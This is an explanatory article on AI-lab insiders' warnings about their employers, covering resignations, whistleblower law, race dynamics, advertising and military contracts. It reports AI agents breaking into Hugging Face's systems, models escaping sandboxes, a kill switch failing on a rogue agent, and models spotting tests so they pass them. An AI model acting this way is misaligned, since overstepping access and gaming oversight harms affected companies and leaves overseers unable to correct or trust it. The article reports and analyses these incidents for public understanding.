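# AI lab insiders' warnings about their employers' goals, and how those warnings reach policy

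## Who the insiders are and what they mean by a developer's goals

Since 2023, a growing number of people who build or test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly warned about their current or former employers. Most work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, or Google DeepMind. Their complaints differ in detail, but all concern the companies' goals, which the insiders think are either wrong in themselves or too dangerous to pursue at the present speed. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for such warnings, partly because officials know little about these companies beyond what the companies tell them.

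### What insiders see

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which handle a wide range of tasks. California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States, defines frontier models more precisely as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

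An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with first-hand knowledge of a developer's work. Many of those who speak up belonged to safety teams. Safety staff test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon. They also build filters and monitors meant to stop misuse, and attack these defences to find weaknesses. Some research how to control systems more capable than today's. Insiders can also come from other teams. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in his resignation post that he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Revkin reproduced the post in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026).

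Insiders have access that outside critics lack. They work with models before the public does, and often with versions the public never gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies keep for their own research. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer has, such as reading the company's code or launching a training run. Staff see the test results, including the bad ones, and some staff see how managers decide whether to release a model.

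*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that outsiders lack and that developers should disclose about models in internal use. These include how far the internal model's abilities exceed those of the public one, whether it runs for minutes or for days without a human steering it, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors and, if so, whether it succeeded.

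Insiders can still be wrong, despite their access. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' charge that OpenAI and Anthropic hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. Its writers reply that they have talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who see unreleased models and sound increasingly "spooked". That is decent evidence that the insiders are sincere, but weaker evidence about superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work), because even an insider's claim about a system nobody has built is a forecast. Staff can also miss things in existing models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

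### Three senses of "goals"

An insider who objects to a company's goals may mean its stated mission, the purpose the company gives for its existence in founding documents, published policies and executives' speeches. Anthropic began with the explicit goal of creating safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). An insider who complains about the mission is accusing the company of breaking a promise, and outsiders can check part of that accusation by comparing old documents with new ones. For example, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

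A developer's "goals" may also mean the aims that its budgets, schedules and products reveal, whatever its documents say. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, wrote on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Complaints like this are about quantities, such as how much computing power the safety teams got, how many days of testing came before a launch, and how often a commercial deadline overrode an objection. Those figures are internal to the company, so outsiders usually have to take the insider's word or the employer's.

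The third meaning is the long-range aim of building superintelligence, which insiders don't need to expose because it is already public. Kwon and Casper quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on his goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Such a system would be a large step towards self-improving AI, which does much of the work of building its own more capable successors. The dispute is over whether any private company should pursue superintelligence now, and a company could be wrong to do so even if it had kept all its promises.

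An insider may accept one of these complaints and reject the others, believing, for example, that the company is racing but that its staff are sincere about safety. The stated mission can even be the reason for racing. *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Coxon thought his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

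### The goals of the AI system itself

An AI system can also have goals, separate from its developer's. A system's "goal" here means a stable tendency to bring about some outcome, and does not imply wishes or feelings. Developers adjust a modern model's many numerical parameters until its outputs score well in training, rather than writing its goals in line by line. The resulting tendencies may differ from the ones they wanted.

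Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the common, slightly broader definition, under which the system should act in accordance with human intentions or values. He then separates the places where it can go wrong. The objective may be badly specified, the humans and the system may hold different information, and there is the further matter of the "principals", the people on whose behalf the system acts. The word causes trouble in policy. *'AI Alignment' placeholder*

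*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing between kinds of alignment, although auditing for demographic bias and auditing for the ability to self-replicate may need very different methods. Insiders who warn about superintelligence mostly use "alignment" to mean control, or whether the makers can set the system's aims at all.

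A well-meaning company may build a system that pursues something nobody chose, and a reckless one may build a system that does exactly what its owners say. Insiders see time pressure as the link between a company's goals and its system's goals. No one yet has a method for setting the aims of a system far more capable than its makers, and finding one will take years of research. Competition shortens the time available for that research, and self-improving AI would shorten it further. A company in a hurry may therefore build a system whose aims it cannot set, whatever its mission.

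Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, accepts the argument's starting point. Financial Express quotes him as saying that the company has no plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence", though he rates the risk from current models as low. The rest of the argument is more disputable. It fails if the methods that work on current models keep working on stronger ones, and it loses much of its practical force if one company's delay gives the lead to a less careful rival.

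### Contracts, pay and punishment

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids revealing confidential information. It would stop a former employee from publishing an unreleased test result, but not from calling the company careless. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts.

AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or share-like units) that vests, meaning employees earn it in stages. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), giving up equity he had not yet earned. By contrast, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI researcher whose vested equity was under threat and who had to weigh it against a lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

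Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment because of a disclosure. It is difficult to show that the disclosure was the reason, since an employer can usually name another. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making.

### Four ways of objecting

Insiders can object inside the company, resign with a public statement, sign a collective letter, or report to an authority. People move between these, often in that order. Newspapers tend to call all of them whistleblowing, but the legal protections are narrower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)*, which a state working group prepared, notes that existing protections tend to apply only when the whistleblower raises an appropriate topic and follows an established reporting procedure. SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing,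 managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

| Act | Audience | Position under SB 53's special protection |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting internally | Managers, colleagues, directors | Protects a covered employee who tells a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
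| Resigning with a public statement | Press and public | Does not list the press or public as recipients |
| Signing a collective letter | Companies and public | Does not list the public as a recipient |
| Reporting to an authority | Attorney General or a federal authority | Protects a covered employee whose report meets the conditions on subject matter |

Axios' headline called Coxon a "whistleblower", which is fair in everyday speech. But a post on a social network is not sent to any of the recipients the statute lists, and a pretraining researcher may not count as a covered employee.

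Many warnings are also unprotected because of their subject matter. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from June 2024, says that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories accepted that staff should first raise concerns through an anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, but only once such a process existed.

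### The information gap

These warnings matter more because officials mostly cannot see inside the labs for themselves. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. AI products on the market at least generate complaints, outside research and press coverage, which models used only inside a company do not. Regulators also cannot ask for test results from a system they don't know exists.

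But a model can cause harm before it is released. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about risk mitigations. It also cites the tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. The tobacco case shows that companies can publicly cast doubt on a risk they privately know about, but it does not establish that AI developers are doing so.

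The law has since narrowed the gap. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, by default every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the companies write the risk summaries themselves, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in the act for verifying them independently. The public sees less than the state does, since the act exempts the incident reports and internal-use assessments from California's public records law.

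Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since details of internal systems could help a competitor or show an attacker how to get past a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive material to regulators and trusted third parties. As an example of useful access, they cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein had the company's cooperation, but an insider can tell an official what to ask for even when a company has offered nothing. For this reason, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats whistleblowing as especially useful where trade secrecy hides the facts.

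The gap is still a political issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, they and outside groups signalled that their oversight agenda would include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

### Timeline

- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves Google to speak freely about risk. More than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers sign a statement on extinction risk, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).
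- May 2024: Jan Leike leaves OpenAI.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- 15 May 2025: Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- 9 February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, announces his resignation, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recorded.
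- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- Late September 2026: Grassley seeks to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

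## The concern that companies are racing to build superintelligence

The most serious charge insiders make is that the leading developers are racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that the outcome could be human extinction. The people who have resigned over this worked at three companies in quite different jobs, yet most of them give much the same argument. They also mix what they saw at work with what they expect to happen.

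### What the departing staff said

Daniel Kokotajlo was an early example. Fortune (2024) reported that he joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Leike and the other head of OpenAI's superintelligence team resigned the next month, and more researchers had followed by August. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the number of departures only weakly supports Kokotajlo's view.

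Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 is much vaguer. As the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, he was well placed to know how the company handled danger, but Entrepreneur noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. He wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", without saying who applied the pressure or what anyone had set aside. His best-known line, that the world is in peril, was only partly about AI. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes the rest of the passage, which adds "a whole series of interconnected crises". According to Tech Brew (2026), he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. His letter is first-hand evidence that some safety staff at Anthropic felt under pressure, but it made no testable forecast and did not clearly accuse the company of racing.

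On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon, 27, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that people at Anthropic had but raced anyway.

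Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed the thread at length in Turkish. In the thread, Coxon called entering the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a pace, but less hopeful about the rest of the world. He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

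Coxon's first-hand evidence is more about what his colleagues believe than about how the companies behave. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press privately admit that they are afraid. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic, where he worked for only four months, compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". When he called the companies irresponsible, he was therefore criticizing their decision to race, not reporting misconduct. He also predicted that models will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power.

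Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger, the alignment lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that more senior staff are more worried. These posts corroborate Coxon's account of what people inside Anthropic believe, though they cannot show that the belief is true.

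Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation on LinkedIn the following Monday, 14 September. Asianet Newsable quotes him as being "extremely concerned by the default trajectory of this technology". He had first-hand knowledge of the field, and judged that researchers' understanding of how to train systems that want what people want is "extremely rudimentary" and that capabilities are improving much faster than alignment research. His fear that misaligned systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity is a forecast, and he said the outcome was not settled. He wanted companies to coordinate and end what he called a "manic race".

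David Robinson said the most about how a developer works from day to day. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's policy on dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In early October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic, which The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* summarised. He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

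Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes Robinson calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. In an NPR interview carried by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots but was too loose for agents, AI programs that take actions in the world. In the near term, he worried about attacks on power, water and nuclear command systems. Loss of control worried him most, but he said it was "still a little ways out" and added that this was only what he thought.

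### The argument in steps

Put together, the statements of Coxon, Chughtai and the colleagues who endorsed Coxon amount to the following argument.

1. The leading companies aim to build self-improving AI and, by means of it, superintelligence.
2. Nobody can reliably set the aims of such a system.
3. Competition stops any one company from slowing down for long enough to learn how.
4. So the present course risks a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

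The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which the insiders usually leave implicit, that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could do enormous harm and that people could not switch it off in time. Coxon addresses the first part when he writes of systems that acquire "real power and resources". Robinson addresses the second when he worries that a system with its own agenda and strong hacking abilities would be difficult to shut down. Someone who expects computing hardware to remain easy to disconnect, for example, could accept all three numbered premises and still reject the conclusion.

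### The aim of self-improving AI

The companies say publicly that they aim to build superintelligence, so the first premise hardly depends on insiders' testimony. Altman has given a date for an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI still appears to be working towards more powerful systems. Nolan reports that in September OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Training began on 28 August, less than two months after the worst safety incident in the company's history.

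Insiders have been wrong before about how close the companies are to superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That failed prediction suggests that confidence inside a lab is a poor guide to dates, which matters for Coxon's "end of the decade". It does not refute the newer predictions, because models have become far stronger since 2023, and Chughtai points to agents that now solve difficult mathematical problems.

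### Control over a system's aims

For the second premise the insiders have two kinds of evidence: what specialists admit, and how models behave.

The admissions are strong evidence that nobody can align superintelligence now. Hubinger has conceded that Anthropic lacks a plan for doing so and is not clearly on track to get one. He gains nothing obvious by saying this while his employer prepares to sell shares to the public. Marks says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Chughtai, at a rival company, reached the same view. But none of them can know whether someone will find a method in time, so the claim that nobody will be able to align superintelligence when it matters is a forecast.

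The most prominent evidence from AI systems' behaviour is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, during a test of cybersecurity skills, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, although nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident to date.

Insiders draw different lessons from the attack. Marks cites it and similar cases at other developers as a sign that researchers cannot reliably align their models. Chughtai thinks it shows how fast capabilities are advancing. Robinson blames working habits, and in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* he calls such incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Coxon saw the attack as a warning shot that had made agreements between American companies more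 feasible.

All four readings are compatible, but the attack supports some better than others. It shows that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, which OpenAI accepts, and that agents can pursue a task by means their developers never wanted. It is much weaker evidence that the agents had stable aims of their own, because they were being tested on hacking and hacked something they should not have. A later incident comes closer to the feared case. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson's essay cites a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

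Tests could in principle show whether a model's aims are sound, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Coxon told Axios that this is now "just a daily fact" of the work. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes Robinson's worry that a model could recognise an alignment test, behave well enough to score highly, and then behave differently in real use. Bad test results are still informative, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run tests, in 1.5% of test runs.

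Executives at both companies reply that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, Nolan reports, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. That may well be true, and it counts against the view that models simply get worse as they get stronger. But the executives concede that a lapse by a more powerful model can do more damage, so their claim about typical behaviour does not answer the worry about rare failures. If failures become half as frequent but ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times larger.

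### Competition

Company leaders accept the third premise most readily. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and who urge governments and rivals to impose restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The financial stakes are large, with both OpenAI and Anthropic preparing in September 2026 to list on the stock market, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

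Yet the premise is false if taken literally, because both companies slowed down that summer, pausing some training after their models' break-ins. In a reply to Robinson carried by The Standard, OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and makes sure its models do not outgrow its ability to manage and secure them. Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

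A weaker version of the concern could still be true: a company can stop for weeks but not for the years that alignment may require. OpenAI's new training run in late August is consistent with that version. The companies' replies do not settle the question, because neither specifies what result would trigger a pause or how long one would last.

The popularity of this premise is also a little suspicious, because a chief executive who says that no company can stop alone is also explaining why his own has not stopped. Coxon himself told Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead.

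Robinson instead blames culture. He writes about "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", and says that the industry needs to talk about culture more than about specific rules or new laws. If he is right, OpenAI could fix much of the problem alone by hiring people from aviation and nuclear power and giving them time. Coxon's view implies that a company that did this would fall behind, and that only an agreement between companies or governments would help.

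A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. That describes the effect fairly, but Coxon did ask for something. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", along with the pacing agreements and the possible temporary ban. Ordinary readers can do little about these directly, but legislators can act on them.

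### How likely a catastrophe is

The conclusion is only that the present course risks catastrophe, so a modest probability is enough to support it. The insiders' estimates vary widely. Hubinger puts the probability at more than 10% within a decade. Financial Express attributes that figure to Anthropic, but Hubinger gave it as his personal opinion. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist at Resolution, wrote in Time in October that there is about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

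Wider surveys give lower figures. Nolan cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause was people losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. The answers evidently depend on the wording of the question, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not very informative.

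Unnamed critics quoted in Financial Express say that extinction warnings are unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. They are right about the numerical estimates, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. A figure like Hubinger's expresses his degree of belief and is not a measurement. The premises behind the warnings are easier to test. Outsiders can check whether companies are automating their own research, whether models misbehave when cues suggest that nobody is monitoring them, and whether companies that promise to pause do so. Evidence on these points could make the warnings much more or less credible, even if nobody calculates the chance of extinction.

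Others reject the warnings more bluntly. Asianet Newsable reports that President Donald Trump has dismissed fears of catastrophic AI as overblown, but that dismissal by itself does not show which step in the argument fails. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more specific. According to Tom's Hardware, he called Anthropic's concerns a "distraction", said that unsafe labs should shut down, and pointed out that companies may already face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Huang has a commercial stake, since Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train these models, but his point has force for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue, and much less for a disaster that leaves nobody able to bring a claim.

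The same worry about irreversible harm complicates Robinson's comparison with airports and nuclear power stations. Those industries have layers of redundancy, so that one tired mechanic cannot cause a crash, but they learned how to build in that redundancy from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown, so AI developers may not get a second attempt. That is a good reason to borrow the older industries' methods now, but they may not transfer, because engineers know how a reactor fails and nobody yet knows much about how a superintelligent system would.

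### The case for staying at the frontier

If people at Anthropic believe all this, their decision to keep building needs explaining. Coxon says they trust no rival to be as careful, and that reasoning has some merit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the direction of his proposal. They would probably have paid less attention to a company without a leading model. Safety researchers also learn more from the strongest systems than from old ones.

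Every developer can apply this reasoning to itself. If each believes it is the most responsible, each has a reason to hurry, and a careful company adds to the pressure it complains about. To gain influence by leading, a company also has to keep up with the least careful of its serious rivals. Coxon objects that trying to solve alignment at speed should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and he does not think anyone has earned that confidence. His critics could reply that resigning also requires some confidence, since it leaves the decisions to colleagues who worry less. He acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race.

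According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in OpenAI's thinking, but that the speed of events made this next to impossible. Hubinger and Marks evidently believe one person can change Anthropic from within. They could all be right, since the two companies differ and a head of alignment research has more influence than someone who oversees safety reports.

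### Who leaves and who speaks

People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of staff. An engineer who thinks the danger is small has no reason to quit over it, and newspapers would not report it if he did. Safety teams also attract people who are already worried. Jacob Silverman, writing in the New York Times, also suggested a career motive for these resignations. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) relays his observation that most departing safety researchers join competing AI companies, which makes their resignation letters "de facto cover letters".

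That description doesn't fit Sharma, who planned to study poetry, or Coxon, who gave up equity at Anthropic and told other researchers to stop putting their heads down. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, but his statement that its staff had failed to grasp the stakes did little to promote the company's value.

The views of people who stay are a better check on the selection effect. Besides Hubinger and Marks, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Most of them had not resigned, so the worry extends well beyond those who left. But the signatories were also self-selected, and Marks's remark about senior staff is his impression of his colleagues. A confidential poll of everyone at these companies, including product engineers, would show how common the worry is. The AI Impacts survey is the nearest substitute,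 but it surveyed researchers across the whole field four years ago.

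## The concern that revenue and large customers displace the stated mission

An insider can think human extinction unlikely and still believe that a developer has strayed from its mission, and the usual complaint is about money. Training a frontier model costs more than donors will give, so a company turns to investors and customers, who want growth. Managers then watch users, revenue and launch dates, because the next round of funding depends on them. Chips and good engineers are scarce, and they go to the projects that improve those figures. Safety work rarely improves them, so a safety team can lose staff, computing power or testing time without anyone deciding to abandon the mission.

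Revenue and large customers could displace a lab's mission even without a race, since a company with no rivals might still prefer profitable work to careful work. One reply is that revenue also pays for safety research, and that a company without revenue has no frontier models to make safe. The insiders' case therefore depends on particular decisions that money appears to have changed.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

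In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of its computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never delivered it. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often turned down requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

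Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024). He added that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, so a named source supports part of what the anonymous sources said.

OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so a team that had received little after ten months could in theory have caught up later. Product teams were presumably refused computing power quite often as well. But a reserved share is meant to spare a team from competing for chips every week, so the reservation was not worth much if managers were refusing the team's ordinary requests.

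OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the two resignations and moved the remaining members into other research groups. By late August, other researchers had also left, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Todor Markov and John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, Fortune reported. Leike went to Anthropic. Alignment research continued at OpenAI, but without a separate group that had its own leaders and its own claim on the company's chips.

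### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig was more worried about what commercial pressure would do to users. She spent two years at OpenAI, where she guided safety policies and helped shape how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she left on 9 February 2026, just after OpenAI introduced advertisements into ChatGPT. Her New York Times essay was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

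Hitzig objects to what OpenAI could do with what people have told its chatbot. Users have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Hitzig calls these disclosures an "archive of human candor" and thinks using them to sell advertising creates a serious risk of manipulation. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that models are expensive to run.

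Like Facebook, an AI company that depends on advertising earns more when people stay longer and reveal more about themselves, because advertisers pay for attention. Its product designers have a reason to make the chatbot flattering or hard to stop using, even if no manager tells them to. Subscriptions create less of this pressure, because a subscriber who uses the chatbot for five minutes pays the same as one who uses it for five hours and costs the company less to serve.

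OpenAI had tried to answer such worries in advance by promising that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see users' conversations, and that it would not optimise the product for time spent. Hitzig did not accuse the company of breaking these promises, but she doesn't trust it to keep them, and the history gives her some support. Tangermann pointed out in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" only two years earlier. OpenAI was by then losing billions of dollars every quarter. Altman's remark had not ruled advertising out, but losses that large would lead a company to turn to it sooner.

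Gizmodo found Hitzig's warning more concrete than the one Mrinank Sharma had issued on leaving Anthropic the same week, but it is still a forecast. It would gain support if OpenAI let advertisers target people based on what they had confided, or began tying product managers' pay to hours of use. Keeping its rules unchanged through several years of financial pressure would count against the forecast. Hitzig thought the important question was how to fund these tools while avoiding both "excluding people from these tools and potentially manipulating them as consumers". A high subscription price, for example, would reduce manipulation but exclude people who couldn't pay.

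### Military customers

A single large customer can apply pressure more directly, by threatening to punish a supplier that refuses its terms. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Trump administration labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which sharply limits its dealings with military contractors. On 9 March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits challenging the designation.

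Thirty-seven engineers, researchers and other professionals at Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI filed a legal brief supporting the company, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the signatories included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies.

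The brief was aimed at the government, but in late February hundreds of people at the two companies had also signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, and Altman said it respected both limits.

None of this is good evidence that military money has corrupted the developers, since Anthropic gave up business to keep its restrictions. But any company watching the dispute could see that a refusal might lose it far more than one contract, because military contractors would have to avoid it too, so the next company may give way earlier and more quietly.

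Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that an elected government, not a private company, should decide which lawful uses the armed forces make of a technology. That is a serious objection to letting chief executives set military policy, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier for refusing a customer's terms, since suppliers are normally free to refuse.

Staff protest has worked before, for a time. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google chose not to renew the contract. The company also pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

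### Nonprofit control and the profit cap

Managers can revise a rule about advertising or weapons whenever it becomes too expensive. OpenAI's founders tried to prevent this by writing the mission into the organisation's legal form, establishing it in 2015 as a nonprofit with the charitable purpose of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

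By 2019 OpenAI's leaders wanted to raise billions of dollars, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a legal duty to humanity, not to the investors. OpenAI also capped what investors could earn, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

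A cap that high hardly restrains a company in ordinary times, because investors have a strong incentive to push for growth until they reach it, so the everyday restraint had to come from the board. The cap would matter if AGI produced wealth on an unprecedented scale, since most of the surplus would then go to a charity.

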